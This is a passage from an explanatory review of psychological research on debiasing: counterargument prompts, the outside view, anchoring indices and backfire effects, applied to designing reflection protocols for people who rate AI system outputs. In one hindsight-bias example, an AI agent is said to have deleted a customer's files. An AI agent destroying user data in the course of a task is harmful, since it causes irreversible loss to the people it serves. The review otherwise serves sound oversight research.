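# Instructed reflection as a remedy for biased judgment: counterarguments, the outside view and debiasing training

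## What instructed reflection is and which errors it targets

Instructed reflection is thinking further about a judgment by following steps that someone else has set. The steps may include listing reasons why a first answer could be wrong, looking up how similar cases turned out before making an estimate, or applying what an earlier lesson taught. Psychologists have tested such instructions since the 1970s as part of research on debiasing. Debiasing is any attempt to bring judgments closer to a stated standard of correctness by reducing errors that lean in a predictable direction.

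The research bears on a practical problem in overseeing artificial intelligence (AI). Developers train many AI systems partly on approval. An overseer, who may be a person or another model, rates the system's answers, and training then makes highly rated kinds of answers more frequent. If the overseer's first reaction is biased, training will reward whatever triggers the bias. Some therefore propose to count only the judgment that the overseer reaches after reflection. To make that proposal definite, someone has to write a reflection protocol, a set of steps that a judge must complete before the judgment counts. Whoever writes the protocol has to know which errors such steps can correct.

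### Bias and random error

Suppose that five overseers score an answer which, on an agreed marking scheme, deserves 70 points out of 100. If they give 78, 79, 80, 81 and 82, they agree closely and are all too generous, by 10 points on average. If they give 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80, their average is exactly right, although only one of them is. The generous panel has a bias, an error that leans the same way across many judgments. The other panel has random error, or scatter. A common measure of inaccuracy, the mean squared error, splits into these two parts:

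mean squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

For the generous panel this gives 100 + 2 = 102, and for the scattered panel 0 + 50 = 50. Averaging a panel's scores removes much of the scatter but none of the bias, so bias needs its own remedy. In *A User's Guide to Debiasing*, Soll, Milkman and Payne (2015) use "debiasing" more broadly, to include techniques for making people use their information more consistently. The narrower sense is more useful to an overseer's employer, who can often deal with scatter by hiring a second overseer.

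Soll and colleagues define a bias as a deviation from an objective standard, and they distinguish errors about the world from failures of consistency. A person who prefers $20 today to $25 in a week, but $25 in 51 weeks to $20 in 50 weeks, has made no factual mistake, but the two preferences are inconsistent. Overseers need both kinds of standard. They can check a mathematical answer against the solution, but when they compare two essays, the only available test may be whether their verdict stays the same when the essays swap places on the screen.

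Without a standard for the correct answer, an experimenter can easily mistake a change in judgment for an improvement. In *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts*, Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2018) asked Swedish judges how much a criminal record damaged a witness's credibility. They set no correct answer in advance and decided to count a lower average rating among judges who first wrote down reasons as a sign of debiasing, although a lower rating could equally have been a worse one.

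### Five common biases

Anchoring occurs when a numerical estimate is pulled towards a value the person has just considered. An overseer who has seen a colleague's score of 90 will tend to give a higher score than one who has seen a 50. According to Soll and colleagues, this happens partly because the anchor leads people to recall facts that agree with it, so facts favouring other values never come to mind.

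Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek evidence that fits what one already believes, or to give such evidence more weight. For example, a reviewer who thinks at first glance that a program works may then test only inputs that are likely to work. Axt and To (2024), in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, attribute the bias partly to how people interpret evidence they already have, so collecting more evidence may not correct it.

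People are overconfident when they are right less often than their stated confidence implies, as when someone claims to be 90 per cent sure of each of a hundred answers and gets seventy right. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, suspected that this happens because people look for support for the answer they tentatively prefer, either while searching their memory or afterwards, when they judge how sure they are. People can be well calibrated, and Fischhoff (1985), in *Prejudices about Bias*, gave the example of American weather forecasters, who saw rain on about 70 per cent of the occasions when they were 70 per cent confident of it. Their employer gave them prompt, unambiguous feedback and rewarded candour about the limits of their knowledge. An overseer who never learns whether an approved answer was right lacks that feedback.

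Hindsight bias makes people think a known outcome was predictable. After an AI agent has deleted a customer's files, an investigator who reads the log may think anyone would have predicted the deletion. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) links this bias to overconfidence, since people who find the past unsurprising underestimate how much they still have to learn.

The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own tasks will take. For example, a programmer promises a repair in two days even though each of the last five repairs took a week.

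Choosing overseers with higher cognitive ability would help with only some of these errors. Soll and colleagues report that overconfidence and hindsight bias correlate with cognitive ability, but anchoring does not.

### Three families of instruction, and their neighbours

Researchers have tried three main kinds of instructed reflection. The first asks the judge for counterarguments. In its best-known form, "consider the opposite", the judge must give reasons why their current answer, or a value someone has suggested, may be wrong. The second asks for the outside view, a forecast that starts from the results of similar past cases and only then turns to the details of the case at hand. The programmer would begin with the five repairs that took a week. The third, debiasing training, uses a lesson, video or game to teach people to recognise and correct biases in their later judgments.

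Reviewers disagree on whether prompts for counterarguments are a form of training. Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions*, count them as training because they are thinking strategies that people can learn. Axt and To group training with attempts to raise people's ability, and "consider the opposite" with changes in how people process a decision. Their division is more useful for writing a protocol, because a prompt reaches the overseer during the judgment, while a lesson works only if the overseer recalls it at the right moment and sees that it applies.

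Incentives, warnings and redesigned choices have the same purpose, but they do not prescribe steps for thinking. An incentive, such as a payment for accuracy, gives people a reason to try harder and leaves the method to them. Accountability, the requirement to justify a decision to others, is a related device. A warning alerts people that a bias may be affecting their judgment. Soll and colleagues expect little from merely advising people to watch for moments when they are tired or moody, because people tend to miss in themselves the biases they readily detect in others.

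Redesign, which Fasolo and colleagues call choice architecture, changes the structure of the decision or the presentation of the information so that a less biased judgment takes no extra effort. For example, software can hide a colleague's score until the overseer has entered one, which removes the anchor without requiring the overseer to reflect. Some interventions are both redesign and instruction, such as a form that will not accept a score until the overseer has written two counterarguments.

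It is still unclear whether debiasing or choice architecture works better. Fasolo and colleagues collected 100 experiments published between 1986 and 2022. Of these, 32 tested debiasing in their sense (training, warnings and feedback), 62 tested choice architecture and 6 combined the two, but none compared the two approaches directly. Of the 32 debiasing experiments, 23 took place in laboratories and only 5 in the field.

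### Measuring a reduction

Studies of debiasing use many different scales, so researchers often report a standardised effect size. This is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely individuals differ:

d = (mean of one group − mean of the other) / standard deviation

The statistic g is nearly the same quantity, corrected for small samples. By convention, a value of about 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, the average member of the better group scores higher than 58 per cent of the other group when d is 0.2, and higher than 79 per cent when d is 0.8.

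Training can have a respectable effect size (d) and still leave a large bias. If untrained overseers overrate answers by 12 points on average and trained ones by 8, with a standard deviation of 10, d is 0.4, but two thirds of the bias remains. If the overseers differed more from one another, with a standard deviation of 20, the same four-point reduction would give a d of only 0.2. Anyone writing a protocol should therefore also ask for the bias in its original units.

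The measured effect also depends on the comparison group. *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?*, a comparison of experimental techniques, reports that asking people to justify their decisions had an effect of d = 0.19 on reflection scores. It also notes that Isler and colleagues had found an effect of 0.47 for the same technique against a passive control group.

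Anchoring has a measure of its own, the anchoring index. Its classic illustration comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of their participants, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate of that percentage. When the wheel showed 10, the typical estimate was 25. When it showed 65, the typical estimate was 45. The index divides the gap between the estimates by the gap between the anchors:

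anchoring index = (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20 / 55 ≈ 0.36

An index of 0 means that the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means that the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did. If an instruction brought the two estimates to 30 and 40, the anchors would lose half their effect, with the index falling to 10 / 55, or about 0.18.

Using the index on a protocol requires showing different anchors to different groups, because one person's estimate can't show what they would have answered after seeing another number. The index doesn't measure accuracy: it would be zero if everyone answered 90 whatever the wheel showed, even if 90 was wrong. The wheel's number was plainly irrelevant, so any influence it had was an error, but a colleague's score may carry real information, and an overseer may be right to give it some weight.

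### Matching the remedy to the cause

Early researchers asked why one remedy works where another fails. Fischhoff (1982), in *Debiasing*, compared debiasing to destructive testing in engineering, where the conditions that break a thing show what held it together. He sorted remedies by whether the fault lay with the judge, the task or a mismatch between them. Arkes later proposed a classification by psychological cause, which Lee (2019) summarises in *An indirect debiasing method*.

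Arkes traces errors of judgment to three causes. The first is that people respond unevenly to quantities. The same sum, for example, feels different as a loss and as a missed gain, and restating the loss as a gain can correct the error. The second is irrelevant associations in memory. People who have imagined an event judge it more likely, and "consider the opposite" is a suitable remedy because it brings competing thoughts to mind. The third is that people use a quick strategy because it takes little effort, although they have a better one. Here it makes sense to give them more reason to be careful, for instance through incentives or accountability.

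So extra effort should help only people who already have the right strategy and are not using it. Fischhoff reviewed published attempts to get rid of hindsight bias and overconfidence by fixing supposed flaws in the experimental task, for example by raising the stakes, and found no consistent improvement. Later evidence is slightly more favorable to incentives. In the comparison of techniques that reported the effect of justification, payment raised reflection scores with a d of 0.18, compared with 0.31 for a short debiasing training and 0.58 for a long one. *Reducing the causal illusion*, which studied the tendency to see an effect where a treatment has none, found no conclusive result from payments. The paper suggests that participants saw no reason to change their way of judging because they thought it was appropriate, but concedes that a budget limit and competing goals in the experiment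 may have masked an effect.

Soll and colleagues give an example of a missing strategy. A relative asks you to invest in an online business whose story resembles that of several famous companies that began in a garage. Thinking carefully about the story will not help much unless you know, at least roughly, the rule that the odds of success equal the odds for such ventures in general multiplied by how many times more common the story is among successes than among failures. Suppose one venture in ten succeeds, so the starting odds are 1 to 9, and the garage story is three times as common among successes as among failures. The odds become 3 to 9, or one chance in four. Someone who doesn't know the rule may spend an hour thinking about the founder's talent without considering the ventures that failed.

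People can also think more without considering a wider range of objectives. Bond, Carlson and Keeney, whose work Soll and colleagues describe, asked business students to list every objective that mattered in choosing a summer internship. When they were then shown a longer list, the students ticked an average of 15 objectives as relevant, but they had thought of only about half of these unaided. The researchers asked other participants why they had missed so many. Some admitted to too little effort, but about half said they had concentrated on one category of objectives and overlooked the rest. An instruction to think harder suits people who made too little effort, but those who concentrated on one category needed to be told which others to consider.

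People sometimes know a rule but fail to think of it. Lee had 84 students choose one of two trays and draw a jelly bean from it, with a red bean giving entry to a $50 lottery. One tray held 10 beans, 1 of them red, and the other held 100, 9 of them red. In the control group, 45 per cent chose the larger tray, which had the worse odds, compared with 24 per cent of students who had first been exposed to words such as "probability" and "odds" for a fiftieth of a second each. In a further experiment, on a different bias, the words did not help students who had to keep a nine-digit number in memory. The samples were small, and the first result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.039), so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The pattern fits Arkes's account, with the qualification that a timely cue works only when people have some attention free.

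Choosing a remedy is harder than Arkes's scheme suggests. *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?* points out that later experiments traced single biases to several causes, and that anchoring, which researchers had treated as one phenomenon, turned out to be more than one. For example, two overseers may both move their scores towards a colleague's 90, one because it brought the answer's merits to mind and the other because the colleague is usually right. Asking for counterarguments could help the first overseer but might lead the second to abandon a sensible inference.

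## How to ask for counterarguments, and what the experiments found

Psychologists have tested whether asking people for counterarguments reduces bias in their opinions about social issues, confidence in their general knowledge, forecasts and price estimates. In some experiments most of the bias disappeared, and in others there was no detectable benefit. Much depends on what the prompt asks for.

### Considering the opposite or trying to be fair

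Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, started from an observation they credit to Francis Bacon, that people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with what they currently believe. They ran two experiments with parallel designs. One concerned biased assimilation, the tendency to accept new evidence that supports one's opinion and find fault with evidence that contradicts it. The other concerned how people test a first impression of someone's personality. For instance, someone told that a stranger is outgoing may ask only what she enjoys about parties, a question almost anyone can answer in an outgoing way.

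In both experiments, the researchers led some participants to consider the opposite, either by explicitly instructing them to or by giving them materials that made the opposite possibility more prominent. They told other participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Considering the opposite reduced bias more than telling participants to be fair did, both on social issues and on personality.

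The appeal to fairness was a demanding comparison because people in experiments often guess what the researcher hopes to see and try to produce it. Asking participants to be unbiased makes that hope obvious, so if they had only been trying to please the researcher, this request should have worked at least as well.

A specific instruction can work where an appeal to fairness fails, because the bias comes from not thinking of something, which people can do even when they mean to be fair. Suppose a supporter of the death penalty reads a study which finds that executions do not deter murder. He sincerely tries to be fair, notices a real weakness in the method and marks the study down. He would have excused the same weakness if the study had found the opposite. Trying to be fair does not lead him to make that comparison, but an instruction to imagine the opposite result does.

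### Reasons against one's own answer

In the first experiment of *Reasons for Confidence*, 73 volunteers answered two-choice questions, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome, and gave the probability that each answer was right. They answered one set of ten questions in the ordinary way. For another ten, they first listed reasons for and against each answer in a four-cell table and rated the strength of every reason from 1 to 7. They then chose an answer and stated their confidence.

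Under ordinary instructions, the 68 volunteers with usable data were right 62.9 per cent of the time, with an average confidence of 72.0 per cent. After filling in the table they were right 66.9 per cent of the time, with an average confidence of 69.7 per cent. Their overconfidence therefore fell from 9.1 percentage points to 2.8. This was partly because they were less confident and partly because they got more answers right, although the improvement in accuracy was not statistically significant on its own.

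The researchers ran a second experiment with 200 volunteers to find out which part of the table had helped. This time people chose an answer first and then wrote one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each.

| What participants wrote | Overconfidence without the task (points) | Overconfidence with the task (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All reasons for and against both answers (first experiment) | 9.1 | 2.8 |
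| One reason for the chosen answer | 9.8 | 9.4 |
| One reason against the chosen answer | 7.4 | 5.2 |
| One reason for and one against | 6.7 | 5.7 |

In this second experiment, only asking for a reason against the chosen answer produced a statistically reliable improvement. The improvement was modest and was in calibration, the match between each level of stated confidence and the share of answers that were right at that level. Average overconfidence also fell, but the drop could have been due to chance.

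Writing a supporting reason also takes effort, but it changed almost nothing. This fits the researchers' suspicion that people look for supporting reasons anyway. An employer who requires overseers to justify each score in writing may therefore record the thinking that produced the bias without correcting the bias.

The researchers had expected one reason of each kind to help as well. But the contrary reason people wrote was often secondary to the other, for instance a doubt about whether the supporting reason was valid. Another 44 people wrote a reason for each answer before choosing, and this did not help either. A single contrary reason seems to work better when the form doesn't also ask for a supporting one.

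Even then, people may not follow the form's instructions. Of the 66 people asked to write contrary reasons, 11 wrote only or mostly supporting ones. The researchers left those 11 out of the main analysis, but the improvement remained significant when they were included.

People can also write down an objection and then ignore it. In the first experiment, confidence rose with the total strength of the reasons for the chosen answer (a correlation of 0.56), but had almost no relation to the strength of the reasons against that answer (0.00) or for the rejected one (0.03). Filling in the table lowered confidence on average, but participants did not lower their confidence further when they rated an objection as strong. A protocol should therefore require participants to state both the objection and what difference it makes to their answer.

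### The opposite or any plausible alternative

Many judgments have no single opposite. If an AI system blames a software fault on a full disk, an overseer who doubts this has many other causes to consider. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, asked whether people need to consider the exact opposite or any plausible alternative will do.

They studied a bias in which explaining how something might happen makes people think it more likely. In an early demonstration by Ross and colleagues, participants read the case histories of psychiatric patients and explained why a patient might later have committed suicide, or given money to the Peace Corps. The participants knew that the event was hypothetical, but they thought it more likely after explaining it. Earlier researchers had reduced this bias by also asking for an explanation of the opposite outcome. Most of them had used events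 with only two possible outcomes, which makes it hard to tell why the second explanation helps.

Hirt and Markman's example of an event with more outcomes is a pupil who moves from special education into an ordinary class, and whose marks may rise, stay the same or fall. They distinguished three processes that could produce a less biased forecast:

- People may split the difference between the two outcomes they have explained. Those who explained a rise and then no change would give a more hopeful forecast than those who explained a fall and then no change.
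- People may become confused and choose the middle of the scale. Both groups would then give the same forecast, with little confidence in it.
- People may realise that the result is less predictable than they thought, and go on to imagine further outcomes. Both groups would again give the same forecast, but they would be confident in it, and it would lie wherever the most easily imagined outcome lies.

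The results of their first two studies supported the last of these. The bias fell in every group that explained two outcomes, even when the second was not the opposite of the first, and participants went on to consider outcomes they had not been asked about. In the third study, the benefit depended on how plausible people found the alternative. An overseer can therefore meet the requirement with any serious alternative to the first answer, but a far-fetched one may do little good.

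### How an anchor changes what comes to mind

Counterarguments should also help with anchoring, if the leading explanation of it is right. Mussweiler and Strack (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, call this explanation the selective accessibility model. Suppose someone asks whether the average German car costs more or less than 40,000 marks. To answer, you test whether the price could be 40,000 marks by searching your memory for facts that would fit, such as the price of a Mercedes or a BMW. Those facts are then easier to recall than facts about cheap cars. When you make your own estimate, you rely on what comes to mind most easily, so the estimate is too close to 40,000.

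Chapman and Johnson (1999) hold a similar view in *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values* and describe some of the evidence for it. In one experiment by Mussweiler and Strack, people considered whether Germany's mean annual temperature was above or below a given figure. Those given 20°C were then quicker to recognise words such as "hot" and "sun", and those given 5°C were quicker to recognise words such as "cold" and "snow".

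Chapman and Johnson also observed the effect on attention directly. They asked 24 students how much rent they would pay for various flats. Each flat appeared beside a very attractive or very unattractive one, which served as the anchor. Students had to move a mouse over a box to read about a flat's distance from campus, its appearance or its safety, so the computer could record how long they looked at each. Students with a neutral task looked at a flat's best feature for an average of 1.61 seconds beside an attractive flat and 1.32 seconds beside an unattractive one. Another group, who had to say which feature differed most from the neighbouring flat, showed the reverse pattern, with 1.32 seconds beside an attractive flat and 2.05 seconds beside an unattractive one. The anchor's effect on the rents this group offered was about three quarters smaller. Students who had to name the most similar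 feature behaved much like those with the neutral task.

If anchors work this way, trying harder may not help, because people could just recall more facts that fit the anchor. Mussweiler and Strack describe work by Wilson and colleagues in which offering a prize for the best estimate did not reduce anchoring. Telling people in advance that the number might distort their answers, and in which direction, did not reduce it either. Counterarguments are more promising because they bring to mind the facts that the anchor led people to overlook.

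### Sixty car experts

Mussweiler, Strack and Tim Pfeiffer tried this on 60 German mechanics and car dealers, each with more than five years' experience. An experimenter drove up in a ten-year-old Opel Kadett, said that his girlfriend had dented it, and asked whether it was still worth repairing. He gave the mileage and year and let the expert inspect the car. He told half of the experts that he thought the car was worth 2,800 marks, and told the others 5,000 marks. Each expert then said whether that figure was too high or too low.

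At this point the experimenter told half of the experts that a friend had called the value too high (if it was 5,000) or too low (if it was 2,800), and asked, "What would you say argues against this price?" The other experts went straight to their own estimates. With 15 experts in each group, the average estimates in marks were:

| Figure mentioned | No counterarguments | Counterarguments |
|---|---|---|
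| 5,000 | 3,563 | 3,130 |
| 2,800 | 2,520 | 2,783 |

The anchoring index for the two conditions is:

without counterarguments: (3,563 − 2,520) / (5,000 − 2,800) = 1,043 / 2,200 ≈ 0.47

with counterarguments: (3,130 − 2,783) / (5,000 − 2,800) = 347 / 2,200 ≈ 0.16

One question removed about two thirds of the anchor's effect on experienced people who had the car in front of them. The evidence for this reduction is not strong, because the difference between the two conditions only just reached statistical significance (p of about 0.04). The groups were also too small to show whether the remaining difference of 347 marks was a real effect or chance.

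The prompt's effect on the experts' accuracy is less clear. An independent valuer had put the car at 3,300 marks for a sale to a dealer and 4,500 for a purchase from one. The prompt moved both average estimates closer to the lower price. But it moved the average estimate of the experts who had heard 5,000 further from the higher price, from 937 marks below it to 1,370 marks below.

The experts found it harder to argue against the low figure, giving 1.33 arguments on average against 2,800 marks and 2.67 against 5,000. This was probably because 2,800 was close to what most of them thought the car was worth. When an anchor is nearly right, there may be few arguments against it for the prompt to bring out.

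### Politeness, hints and the direction of the argument

Mussweiler and Strack considered another explanation for their result. A mechanic may not want to insult a potential customer by valuing his car far below the figure the customer has just mentioned. If the customer asks for arguments against that figure, the mechanic can be frank. On this explanation, the prompt changed only what the experts were willing to tell the customer, not their private opinions.

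Two observations count against this. The prompt also raised the estimates of experts who had heard the low figure, and customers have no reason to take offence at hearing that their car is worth more than they thought. Among the experts who had heard the high figure, those who gave more arguments also tended to give lower estimates, but the correlation was weak (−0.39, with 15 people), and the researchers found no reliable correlation among those who had heard the low figure.

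For a stronger test, the researchers removed the reason to be polite. They asked 31 students how likely Chancellor Kohl was to win the next German election, and how likely the opposition leader Oskar Lafontaine was to become a candidate. The students first compared each probability with 20 or 80 per cent, and the researchers explained that a device like a wheel of fortune had picked these numbers. Some students then listed three arguments that the event would happen, some listed three that it would not, and some listed none. The averages below are in standard deviations above or below the typical answer.

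| Anchor | No arguments | Arguments that it will happen | Arguments that it will not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 0.37 | 0.89 | −0.26 |
| 20 per cent | −0.39 | 0.12 | −0.67 |

The arguments changed the estimates even though the anchor was a random number, so politeness towards whoever suggested the anchor cannot be the whole explanation. But the arguments moved estimates by a similar amount whichever anchor the students had seen. Mussweiler and Strack concluded that the anchor and the arguments have separate, additive effects.

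This suggests that the prompt pushes judgments away from the anchor rather than removing the anchor's effect, and the two effects need not be equal. Students who argued against an anchor of 80 per cent ended up lower (−0.26) than students who argued against an anchor of 20 per cent (0.12), so the arguments had more than cancelled the anchors. With about ten students in each group, this could be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that a correction in the right direction will also be the right size.

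In Chapman and Johnson's experiment, by contrast, arguing for the anchor had no detectable effect. In the spring of 1993 they asked students how likely it was that American troops would go to the former Yugoslavia for military action within a year. Students first compared the likelihood with an anchor of 30 or 70 per cent, and some then wrote one reason that supported the anchor or one that contradicted it. Without a reason, the average estimates after the two anchors were 29.5 and 53.5 per cent. With a supporting reason they were 28.8 and 46.0, and with a contradicting reason 35.3 and 41.5. Only the contradicting reason significantly reduced anchoring compared with no reason, and a test across all three conditions was not significant.

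A later experiment used the last two digits of each student's social security number as a random anchor for a question about whether a Republican would win the 1996 presidential election. Again, only a reason against the anchor made a difference.

The disagreement matters because a request for reasons may work as a hint. If someone asks you why 70 per cent is wrong, you may infer that the right answer is lower. Chapman and Johnson replied that, if so, asking for reasons in favour of a high anchor should push estimates higher still, and they saw no such effect. Mussweiler and Strack's students did give higher estimates when they argued for a high anchor. The anchors were random, but the direction of the arguments the students had to list was not, so hints may still be part of the explanation. Perhaps listing three reasons takes people beyond what the anchor had already brought to mind and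 listing one does not, but neither team compared the two. Similarly, if overseers must always explain on a form why a score is too high, scores may fall simply because overseers think their employer wants lower ones.

### Two recent tests

*The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* (Wong and Limongi, 2024) tested the prompt on a task similar to an overseer's. The 406 participants in the second study, who had on average more than six years' experience of rating suppliers, scored a toy supplier from 1 to 9 on cost, quality, service and delivery. All read the same description of its current performance. They also saw last year's scores, which differed between participants only on cost, where the score was either 2 or 8. The instructions said that the four dimensions were independent and that past performance did not necessarily indicate current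 performance. One third of the participants had to give two reasons why last year's cost score was too low (if it was 2) or too high (if it was 8).

Without the prompt, people who had seen the 8 rated the supplier higher on all four dimensions than people who had seen the 2. Among those who had seen the 8, the prompt lowered the average ratings of both cost and quality from 6.21 to 5.75 (d = 0.33 for cost and 0.31 for quality), and the stated likelihood of using the supplier again from 73.5 to 68.2 per cent (d = 0.31). It did not reliably change their service and delivery ratings. Among those who had seen the 2, all the changes went in the expected direction, but none was significant.

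Even the positive results are fragile. The reported p-values below 0.05 are consistent only with one-tailed tests, which count effects only in the expected direction. Each would be above 0.05 under the more usual two-tailed test. The study's analysis of all six groups together found no reliable evidence that the debiasing techniques changed the anchor's effect on any of the four ratings, though it did find such evidence for the likelihood of using the supplier again.

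The paper advises managers to use counterarguments against high anchors. Against low anchors, it recommends first picturing the best and worst possible supplier, which raised the ratings of people who had seen the 2. But the data don't establish that counterarguments work only against high anchors. Asking for counterarguments raised the likelihood of using the supplier again by 5.9 percentage points among people who had seen the 2, and lowered it by 5.3 points among those who had seen the 8. Only the second, smaller change was statistically significant, so the apparent difference between high and low anchors may be due to where the significance threshold happened to fall.

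The anchoring index puts this experiment on the same scale as the earlier ones. For the supplier's cost rating, the index uses an average after the low score of 4.76 with counterarguments and 4.58 without. The paper swaps these two averages in one place, but its other figures fit the order given here.

| Judgment | People analysed, all groups | Index without counterarguments | Index with counterarguments |
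|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a used car | 60 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| American troops in Yugoslavia | 159 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Republican victory in 1996 | 190 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Supplier's cost rating | 406 | 0.27 | 0.17 |

The reduction is smallest, and statistically unreliable, in the largest and most recent experiment. One possible reason is that people had less to correct, because last year's cost score is relevant to judging a supplier in a way that social security digits are not relevant to an election. But small experiments often overstate effects, and the three from 1999 and 2000 predate the widespread use in psychology of preregistration, the practice of publicly fixing one's analysis before collecting data. In the election experiment, for example, Chapman and Johnson analysed only 190 of 234 students, excluding those who gave no usable reason, used the wrong anchor or gave no final estimate.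 Each exclusion may have been justified, but a preregistered plan would have stated the rule in advance.

In the preregistered experiments in *Reducing the causal illusion*, participants played doctors who decided, for each of 30 patients, whether to give a new medicine. Seventy per cent of patients recovered whether or not they received it, so the correct rating of its effectiveness was 0 on a scale from 0 to 100. People who treat nearly everyone rarely see how patients do without treatment, and they tend to conclude that the medicine works.

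Paying participants for accuracy brought no clear benefit. The bonus was worth up to £2 on top of a £1 fee. One experiment announced it just before the rating and a second before the first patient. In both, the data were about five or six times as likely if the bonus had no effect on the ratings as if it had one. A third experiment replaced the bonus with specific instructions that described the usual mistake and told participants to compare recovery with and without the medicine. These instructions reduced the illusion by the equivalent of roughly d = 0.4. The reduction was reliable among participants with an ample budget for the medicine but not among those with a tight one, whose illusion was weaker to begin with. The difference between the two reductions was not itself significant.

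The instructions told people which evidence they were missing, rather than asking them for an argument. People who received them treated fewer patients and so saw more patients recover without treatment. But the instructions also changed the goal from curing as many patients as possible to finding out whether the medicine worked, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the new goal from that of pointing out the missing evidence. An overseer whose employer counts answers approved per hour could face a similar conflict of goals.

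### Choosing the words

Sanbonmatsu, Posavac and colleagues (1998) note that social observers have long urged people to consider the opposite, or the alternatives, before reaching a conclusion. People given only this general advice must notice when it applies and work out what the opposite is. In most of the successful experiments, the researchers had already done this for them. In the anchoring studies, they knew which number was the anchor and told people whether to argue that it was too high or too low. Hirt and Markman chose the outcomes that people had to explain, and the causal-illusion instructions specified the comparison that people tend to neglect.

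This is a serious objection to relying on these results, because nobody will have worked out the opposite for an overseer facing a new case. Mussweiler and Strack claim that a judge who considers the opposite needs to know only that something may be distorting the judgment, not in which direction or by how much. But their car experts heard from the experimenter's "friend" which way the figure was wrong, so the experiment did not test that claim.

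The objection applies less to some experiments than to others. In *Reasons for Confidence*, the request for a contrary reason used the same words for every question, and each volunteer applied it to their own answer, which an overseer can do alone. But a single contrary reason achieved much less there than the full table of reasons, which allowed about three minutes per question. The evidence therefore supports a reusable prompt that asks for a reason against the judge's own answer, though the benefits will probably be smaller than the car experiment would suggest. For anchors, software can supply part of what the experimenters supplied, because it has a record of which score the overseer saw and can insert that number into the question.

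If a judge still has evidence to gather, the request for counterarguments should come first, because an overseer who has tested a program only on easy inputs can't make up for the missing tests by reflecting on the results. Hirt and Markman mention an experiment by Anderson in which explaining both possible outcomes before seeing any information also reduced bias. When the evidence is complete, the request can wait until the judge has a provisional answer, but it should come before the final one. Merely asking someone to think about the case beforehand may do harm. Chapman and Johnson found that anchors had a stronger effect on people who had already thought in detail about what they were judging. This fits their theory that an anchor affects which material people draw on, since those people had more material available.

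Prompts also differ in who produces the opposing considerations. In the experiments by Lord and colleagues, materials that made the opposite prominent and instructions to imagine it both worked better than an appeal to fairness. Supplied arguments could spare an overseer the difficulty of inventing them, but the overseer would then depend on whoever chose them. An advantage of having the judge write the reasons is that someone can check them. In Chapman and Johnson's election experiment, some students wrote remarks such as "I don't know about politics" instead of reasons.

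The request should be for only a few reasons, because asking for many can backfire. Wong and Limongi asked for two, citing earlier work in which two were enough to reduce anchoring in managers' judgments.

### A prompt for one judgment

Suppose that an overseer has to score an AI system's summary of a research paper out of 100 and has already seen a colleague's score of 90. Hiding that score would have been simpler. The prompt below mentions the score, as the anchoring experiments did, but leaves the overseer to decide whether it is too high or too low, so the wording doesn't hint at either. The overseer must give only reasons against the score, tie them to passages that a supervisor can check, and decide how much they matter. The overseer may give them no weight, because the colleague may be right. No experiment has tested this exact wording.

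> A colleague gave this summary 90 out of 100. Before you enter your own score, complete these steps in order.
>
> 1. Is 90 too high or too low? If it seems about right, choose the direction in which it is more likely to be wrong.
>
> 2. Write the two best reasons why 90 is wrong in that direction. For each reason, quote the sentence in the summary that it concerns and the passage in the paper that supports it. If the reason is an omission, quote the passage the summary should have covered. Do not give reasons in favour of 90. If you can find only one good reason, write one.
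>
> 3. For each reason, state how many points it should add to or take from the score, and why. You may answer zero.
>
> 4. Enter your score.

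## When counterarguments backfire or overcorrect

Some psychologists think that asking for ten reasons against a score would work worse than asking for two, because people who struggle to fill a long list may become surer of their first answer. Counterarguments can also push a judgment past the right answer, or make a correct judgment wrong. And people can meet the request by listing objections that they never take seriously.

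### Why a long list might reassure

In 1991 Norbert Schwarz and other psychologists asked people to describe either 6 or 12 occasions when they had behaved assertively, and then to rate how assertive they were. Those who described 12 rated themselves lower, even though they had produced more evidence of assertiveness. The researchers proposed that 12 examples are hard to find, and that people took the difficulty as a sign that they were not very assertive. Psychologists call this the ease-of-retrieval effect.

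Schwarz, Sanna and colleagues (2007), in *Metacognitive Experiences and the Intricacies of Setting People Straight*, trace this inference to the belief that the more examples of something exist, the easier it is to think of some. That belief is generally correct, but it misleads people when the task is hard only because they were asked for too many examples. An overseer who quickly finds two faults in a summary may suspect that there are more. If the form requires twelve, the same overseer may get stuck after seven and conclude that the summary is nearly faultless. People left to themselves tend to stop searching before it becomes difficult, so a form that requires many faults could create a problem that ordinary reflection does not have.

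Schwarz and colleagues describe two findings that count against the idea that the later examples on a long list are less convincing. In one experiment, researchers told participants that unfamiliar background music might interfere with their memory. These participants rated themselves as more assertive when they had listed more examples, so they evidently found the examples convincing once they could blame the music for the difficulty of recalling them. In another, by Wänke, Bless and Biller, people who only read someone else's arguments were more influenced by a long list than by a short one, unlike the people who had written the lists.

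### Sanna's experiments on hindsight and exams

Lawrence Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker applied the idea to debiasing in experiments published in 2002. Participants read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas, learned which side had won, and then listed either a few or many reasons why the war could have ended differently. According to Schwarz and colleagues, listing a few reasons reduced hindsight bias, but listing many increased it above its usual level. In a related experiment, everyone listed five reasons, but some participants also tensed the muscle that furrows the brow, which gives a feeling of mental effort. Those participants showed more hindsight bias than the others.

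Sanna and Schwarz's 2004 exam study covered several biases. Students in a psychology class answered questions 28 days before their first exam, a few minutes before it, or just after they received their grades. Each student listed 0, 3 or 12 thoughts about succeeding or failing. Students found it easy to list 3 and difficult to list 12.

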